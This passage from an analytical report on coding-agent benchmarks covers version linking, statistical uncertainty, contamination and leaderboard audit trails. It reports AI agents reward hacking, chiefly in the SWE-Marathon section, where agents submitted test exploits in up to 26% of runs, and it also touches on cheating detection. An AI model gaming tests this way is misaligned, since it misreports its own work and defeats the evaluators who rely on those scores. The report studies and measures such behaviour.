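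If DeepSWE replaces the hard SWE-Bench Pro tasks and nothing else changes, an agent's index changes by a third of the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks. If an unchanged agent's index jumps from 65 to 76 on the day of the switch, its score on DeepSWE must be 33 points higher than its score on the old tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE at its highest effort setting, so an agent with that score would have solved 37% of the old tasks.

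The jump also differs between agents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% of DeepSWE, and an agent with that score and the same 37% on the old benchmark would gain only 7 points, so subtracting 11 points from every new score would not recover the old index.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had released seven further versions of the index and had changed or removed all three of its original parts. In July, it began counting answers to the questions about code only if they met every criterion. In August, it began giving a zero to runs with detected reward hacking, and in October it dropped DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis publishes this history and intends comparisons only within one version. A chart of scores from May to November would mix changes in the agents with changes in the index.

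### Linking two versions of Terminal-Bench

To convert scores from one version to another, someone has to run the same agents on both. Buchanan and colleagues did this after revising 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to produce version 2.1. They ran 19 combinations of model and harness on each version and fitted a straight line to the scores, in percent:

- score on 2.1 ≈ 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

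The rankings on the two versions were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96, and no agent moved by more than three places.

Suppose agent X scored 60% on version 2.0 and is no longer available. The line predicts it would have scored 2.1 + 1.04 × 60 = 64.5% on version 2.1. Agent Y has run only on version 2.1 and scored 67%. Y's lead is 7 points using the published scores, but 2.5 points using X's predicted score on version 2.1.

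But even the 2.5-point lead is unreliable, because real agents did not all fall on the line. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above it. If X had benefited as much from the repairs, it would have scored over 71% and beaten Y. The line is accurate enough to conclude that X would probably have beaten an agent that scored 50% on version 2.1, but not to rank agents whose scores are close.

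The line fits some agents badly because the repairs did not help all agents equally. The 28 revised tasks raised the average score on the whole benchmark by about 4 points, but five of them account for most of that gain. In one of the five, the success rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old test had rejected valid solutions. An agent that couldn't solve these five tasks gained nothing when the tests improved. The two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1, although the line predicts a gain at every score.

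Some repairs made tasks harder. In one task, a faulty setup had left the grader without the correct answer, so wrong outputs had passed. After the repair, the success rate fell from 53% to 37%. An agent that had benefited from this fault would lose points while others gained.

X and Y can also be compared without the line, on the 61 tasks that did not change, if X's results for each task are available. X's old results on those tasks remain valid as long as X and Y ran under the same conditions. Using fewer tasks makes the comparison less precise. With one run per task, a score of 60% has a standard error of 6.3 points on 61 tasks, compared with 5.2 points on all 89.

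### When a link breaks down

Dong and colleagues needed only three reference agents to link an easier and a harder half of ALE-Bench, the set of optimisation problems. The results were within 1 to 3 points of those from rerunning every old model. This was a favourable case, because both halves came from the same benchmark. Linking bug-fixing tasks with feature-writing tasks would be harder, since an agent can be good at one and mediocre at the other. An error of 1 to 3 points is also too large to rank agents less than a point apart.

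A link also fails if the old version is saturated. Suppose three reference agents score 96%, 97% and 98% on the old version and 50%, 70% and 60% on the new one. The old scores are too close together to show which agent is better, so they can't predict the new ones. The reference agents have to cover a wide range of scores on both versions, so maintainers should link the versions before the old one reaches its ceiling.

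The link also depends on the choice of reference agents. If they are all OpenAI models in Codex, the link may be wrong for Claude models in Terminus-2. If none of them looks up published fixes, the link will be wrong for an agent that does.

Errors accumulate across a chain of links. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, a chain of seven has an error of 2 × √7 ≈ 5.3 points. The total could grow faster if every link is biased towards the same kind of agent.

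### Matching tasks instead of agents

Some comparisons are between two different sets of tasks, with no earlier scores to link. Liang and colleagues reported that models were much better at naming the files that need changes on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from other sources. The gap could be a sign of memorisation, but the other tasks may have been harder.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, repeated the comparison with matched tasks. They paired each of 199 tasks from Verified with another bug fix from the same project. The two fixes in a pair were merged within a year of each other, changed nearly the same number of files, and had issues of similar length. They then removed every pair in which either issue gave away the answer, and one pair in which both issues were about the same bug, which left 100 pairs.

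With up to three guesses, GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched tasks, a gap of 10 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +23). DeepSeek V4 Flash had a gap of 7 points, which was also compatible with zero. The gap that Liang and colleagues found may be real, but this test was too small to confirm it. With the same variation, it would take about 170 pairs for a 10-point gap to reach significance.

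Even a clear difference would not have measured memorisation precisely, because the matched bug fixes are also public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Rerun, regrade or start a new series

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown how a change affects existing results. The first number goes up if the agents have to run again, the second if their saved work only needs regrading, and the third if the old results remain valid. Version 4.0 required a rerun because the maintainers had changed the time and memory limits, removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Version 4.1 changed only the graders, so Artificial Analysis regraded its saved results.

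The same reasoning applies to other benchmarks:

| What changed | What makes the scores comparable |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | Nothing further |
| Held-out tests or the rule for cheating | Regrade the saved work of every agent |
| Instructions, harness, network access, budget or hardware | Rerun every agent |
| Some of the tasks | Compare results on the unchanged tasks, or rerun |
| All of the tasks | Run a varied group of reference agents on both versions |
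| All of the tasks, with no agent run on both | Start a new series |

Regrading is enough only if the agents could not use the tests as they worked. In SpecBench, agents revise their code in response to the visible tests, so changing those tests would change the code, and the agents would have to run again. Regrading to account for cheating also requires complete logs.

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. Maintainers therefore need to test the reference agents on the new benchmark version while those agents are still available, and save their results for each task.

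All of these methods require a record of the settings. CAIS states that it gave each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, so another group can repeat its runs. But Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A useful record includes the model and its effort setting, the harness version, the prompts, network access, all limits, the number of attempts and the rule for handling cheating.

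Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold comes from its experiments with computing resources. If the harnesses or time limits also differ, even a 10-point lead may not be reliable, since changing the harness changed GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about 20 points.

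## Which measurements still tell strong coding agents apart?

Large gaps between agents are easier to trust than small ones, so benchmark developers have looked for tasks that strong agents still often fail. Their replacements for SWE-bench use longer tasks, newer tasks, stricter grading or private code. Some of these benchmarks clearly separated the leading agents at first, but such gaps can close within months.

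### New tasks in existing projects

DeepSWE, from the startup Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. In one task, the agent extends the ABS programming language so that a program can select, say, every second element of an array. The tests check what the code does, not how the agent organised it. The agents have no internet access, and Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submitted its solutions to the projects, so their later history contains no official fix to copy. The projects are public and only the tasks were new, although *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* attributes the low risk of contamination to private code.

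According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 led with 70% when DeepSWE launched in May 2026, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The standard error of that gap is at most about 6.4 points, so the lead was probably real. By September, the four models that Marie compared were within 8 points of each other, and with only 113 tasks, those differences may be due to chance. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a top score of 79.0%, which Meta reported for its own model in October.

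Datacurve's version 1.1 grades each agent's code in a clean environment, separate from the one the agent worked in. This makes the grader harder to tamper with, but agents can still submit memorised solutions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell 16 points on altered DeepSWE tasks, which may be a sign of memorisation.

An unofficial analysis, *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, counts 13,424 runs costing $64,697 in total, or about $4.80 each. At that rate, testing a model four times on every task would cost about $2,200.

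### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give an agent a finished program and its user manual, and ask it to write code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The agent can run the original program, but it can't read its code or go online. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, then compare the behaviour of the two programs.

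This design largely avoids overly strict tests, because the agent can discover any expected output by running the original program. Low coverage is still a problem. The hidden tests run 62% of the PHP interpreter's code and 82% of jq's, which is close to the coverage of those projects' own tests.

None of the nine models in the paper passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs and Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, a difference of one program. Scores near zero distinguish the best models as poorly as scores near 100% do. A few days later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task and was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on all metrics. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page, which has results for 12 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

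Most of the team works at Meta, which develops competing models, but the paper tests only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The average cost per program ranged from $0.03 for GPT-5 mini to $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet made 475 calls per program, compared with 16 for GPT-5.4, so the scores may partly reflect how long a model keeps working.

The models have probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original to make recall less useful. The two Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, so the experiment gives no clear estimate of how much recall helps.

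### Runs that take hours

*SWE-Marathon* has 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as building a chat service similar to Slack. Agents get between two and ten hours. Some tasks supplement hidden tests with an AI agent that operates the finished program in a browser. One chat service passed all the tests of its internal functions, but the browser agent found that users could not get past the registration window.

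In a talk on *SWE-Marathon*, Rishi Desai, its lead author, gave 26% as the best success rate so far. *SWE-Marathon* itself states only that none of its 13 combinations of model and harness exceeded 30%, and the public leaderboard has since changed. Each combination had 100 runs, five per task. For a score of 26%, the standard error is 4.4 points if the runs are independent, but 9.8 points if an agent always solves or always fails a given task. A small lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

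The benchmark is much better at showing differences in how agents behave. A language-model judge read the logs of all 1,300 runs and found attempted reward hacking in 13.8%. The agent submitted an exploit in 10.2% of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a submitted exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 22.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 0.5% |

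GPT-5.5's exploit rate equals the best success rate from the talk only by coincidence. The benchmark's safeguards rejected all 132 submitted exploits, but an exploit that got past both the tests and the judge would have counted as an honest success, so the true exploit rate may be higher. The harness also seems to matter, since reward hacking accounted for 57% of the failures analysed for GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2, compared with 24% in Codex.

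A single run can cost hundreds of dollars, and testing all the combinations costs tens of thousands. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes an even longer benchmark, with 34 tasks, five runs per task and up to 20 hours per run, so testing one model could take 3,400 hours of agent time.

### Fresh tasks every month

SWE-rebench regularly adds tasks from GitHub issues too recent for current models to have memorised. The top three results for the January 2026 tasks, as listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, were:

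| Model | Tasks solved | Published standard error | Solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 1.06 points | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.7% | 1.21 points | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 1.69 points | 60.4% |

These percentages fit 48 tasks with five runs each, which would mean that Opus succeeded in 127 of 240 runs and GPT-5.2 in 124. The published standard errors are too small to include the uncertainty from having so few tasks. With it included, the standard error for Opus would be between 3.2 points (if all tasks were equally hard) and 7.2 points (if it solved each task either always or never). The gap between the top two is smaller than even the lower figure, so they are tied.

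Scores from different months aren't comparable, because some months have harder tasks. On SWE-rebench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.7% on the January tasks and 56.5% in another round. Combining a year of rounds would give almost 600 tasks, but by then new models might have trained on the older ones.

SWE-bench-Live, a project by Microsoft researchers, also adds new tasks over time. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding agent. Fresh tasks reduce contamination but can still have faulty tests, and reviewers have less time to check them before they go into use.

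### Grading code the way a maintainer would

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks for 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each.

The maintainers also defined the grading criteria. A solution that misses a "blocker", a requirement for merging, scores zero. The scores of other solutions depend on weighted criteria such as readability. To reduce overly strict testing, a language model can adapt a test to the function names the agent chose. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix does not detect the problem.

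In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus's 7.1-point lead over GPT-5.5 isn't conclusive, because its standard error could be as high as 5.9 points. On all 150 tasks, Opus scored 51.8%.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the same output. Users see no difference, but the solution fails because a later change to the function could separate the lines. A maintainer might well object to that, but many programmers would consider the task done, so a blocker of this kind can resemble an overly strict test. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged only 68% of human patches that their projects had already accepted, so another maintainer might set different blockers.

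Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026) reports two solve rates. The "basic" rate counts only tests of behaviour, and the second also considers code quality. Claude Opus 5 led the basic ranking in July with 62.1%. Readers can use both rates to see whether a new model writes more working code or just tidier code.

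### Benchmarks that only their owners can run

Cursor's CursorBench consists of ambiguous tasks from real sessions in its editor, many of which involve several files. This makes the tasks realistic and keeps them out of public view. Cursor lists these results, among others, for version 4.1:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
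| Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 45.5% | $1.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Scores vary widely, and the costs help buyers compare models. Fable 5.2 scored lower than Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting and cost about 4.5 times as much. Changing the effort setting moved Neon's score by 20 points, more than the difference between most of the leading models.

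Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but its results page does not give the number of tasks, so readers can't judge what counts as small. The table also leaves out Cursor's own Composer models and OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Cursor competes with several of the companies it ranks, and nobody outside the company can rerun the tests.

OpenAI discloses even less about its internal Expert-SWE benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks or how it had vetted them. The standard error of this 4.6-point gain would be 6.4 points with 100 tasks and 2.0 points with 1,000. Without the number of tasks, readers cannot tell whether the gain is more than noise. OpenAI also has a commercial interest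 in the result because it sells Codex.

### Why hidden tests wear out

Even if an agent never sees the hidden tests, its developers see the scores. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 70% of tasks in the long run, and releases the one that scores highest on a hidden suite. On any particular suite, some versions will score above 70% by chance.

If every success is an independent event with a 70% chance, the best version can be expected to score about:

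| Versions tested | Suite of 100 tasks | Suite of 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 20 | 78% | 74% |
| 100 | 81% | 75% |

On new tasks, the winner would fall back to 70%. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If all 20 versions solve the same 55 of 100 tasks, fail the same 15 and have an even chance of solving each of the other 30, the best one scores about 75%.

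The damage can build up if the company bases its next versions on the winner. Developers learn from each score whether their latest change helped on these particular tasks, so over time they keep changes that happen to suit the suite. A total score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values and reveals less than seven bits of information, while a list of the individual results can reveal up to 100 bits. Reporting only totals therefore slows the leak of information about the tasks but does not stop it.

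Rankings can stay reliable after some reuse of a benchmark, especially if all developers select their models in a similar way. They did when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. But in the table above, a company that tests 100 versions of its model on 100 tasks scores about 6 points higher than one that tests five versions, even if their models are equally good.

Developers can reduce the problem by using one suite to choose between versions and another, which they seldom run, to report the score. SWE-Marathon suits the second purpose because few companies can afford to run it on every version, and its paper recommends it for occasional evaluation rather than routine use during development. Fresh monthly tasks also help, since luck on one month's tasks does not carry over to the next month's.

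### Should every leaderboard publish an audit trail?

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including scores on companies' internal benchmarks. The trail would describe:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the maintainers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

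OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for faulty tasks, but Ganhotra notes that it did not publish its labels for individual tasks. Readers therefore can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate a model's score, and other researchers have had to look for the faults themselves.

But detailed findings can give away answers. An agent can learn exactly how to pass the pylint tests from a note that they require a function called get_annotation. If the note ends up in training data or search results, later models may score higher without being any better at programming.

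How serious this is depends on what is already public. Anyone can look up the fixes and tests for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, so task labels would reveal little new information. The labels would make the hidden requirements easier to find, but evaluators could use them to exclude the faulty tasks, so the case for publishing them is strong for these benchmarks.

Disclosure is riskier for a private benchmark, but its owner could publish the number of tasks, the results of the review and the network settings without revealing any answers. Outside auditors could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the owner could release the full findings when it retires the benchmark. Publishing the results for each task under a random code would also allow paired comparisons between agents. The owner should do this only for released models, because publishing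 such results for every trial version would help developers fit their models to the benchmark.

An audit trail should also state how many versions the developer tested on the suite before choosing one, because picking the version with the best result can inflate the score even when the tasks are flawless.

### Choosing a measurement

Buyers need to know how well an agent does their kind of work and how much the agent costs to use, while researchers who track progress need scores that stay comparable over time.

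Success rates are a poor guide to security. Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark based on real software projects. Detecting cheating requires checking agents' code and logs as well as their scores, because hidden tests did little to help detect it in *EvilGenie*.

| Purpose | Suitable measurements | Main caution |
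|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | A trial on the buyer's own recent tasks; FrontierCode or Senior SWE-Bench for code quality; cost per task | Cognition and Cursor sell agents of their own |
| Tracking progress | ProgramBench or DeepSWE with a fixed version and harness; SWE-rebench, with old and new models on the same month's tasks | Published tasks can enter training data |
| Judging safety | The visible-to-held-out gap from Zhao and colleagues, read together with the held-out score; exploit rates from *SWE-Marathon*; security tests such as SusVibes | Audits miss exploits that leave no trace |
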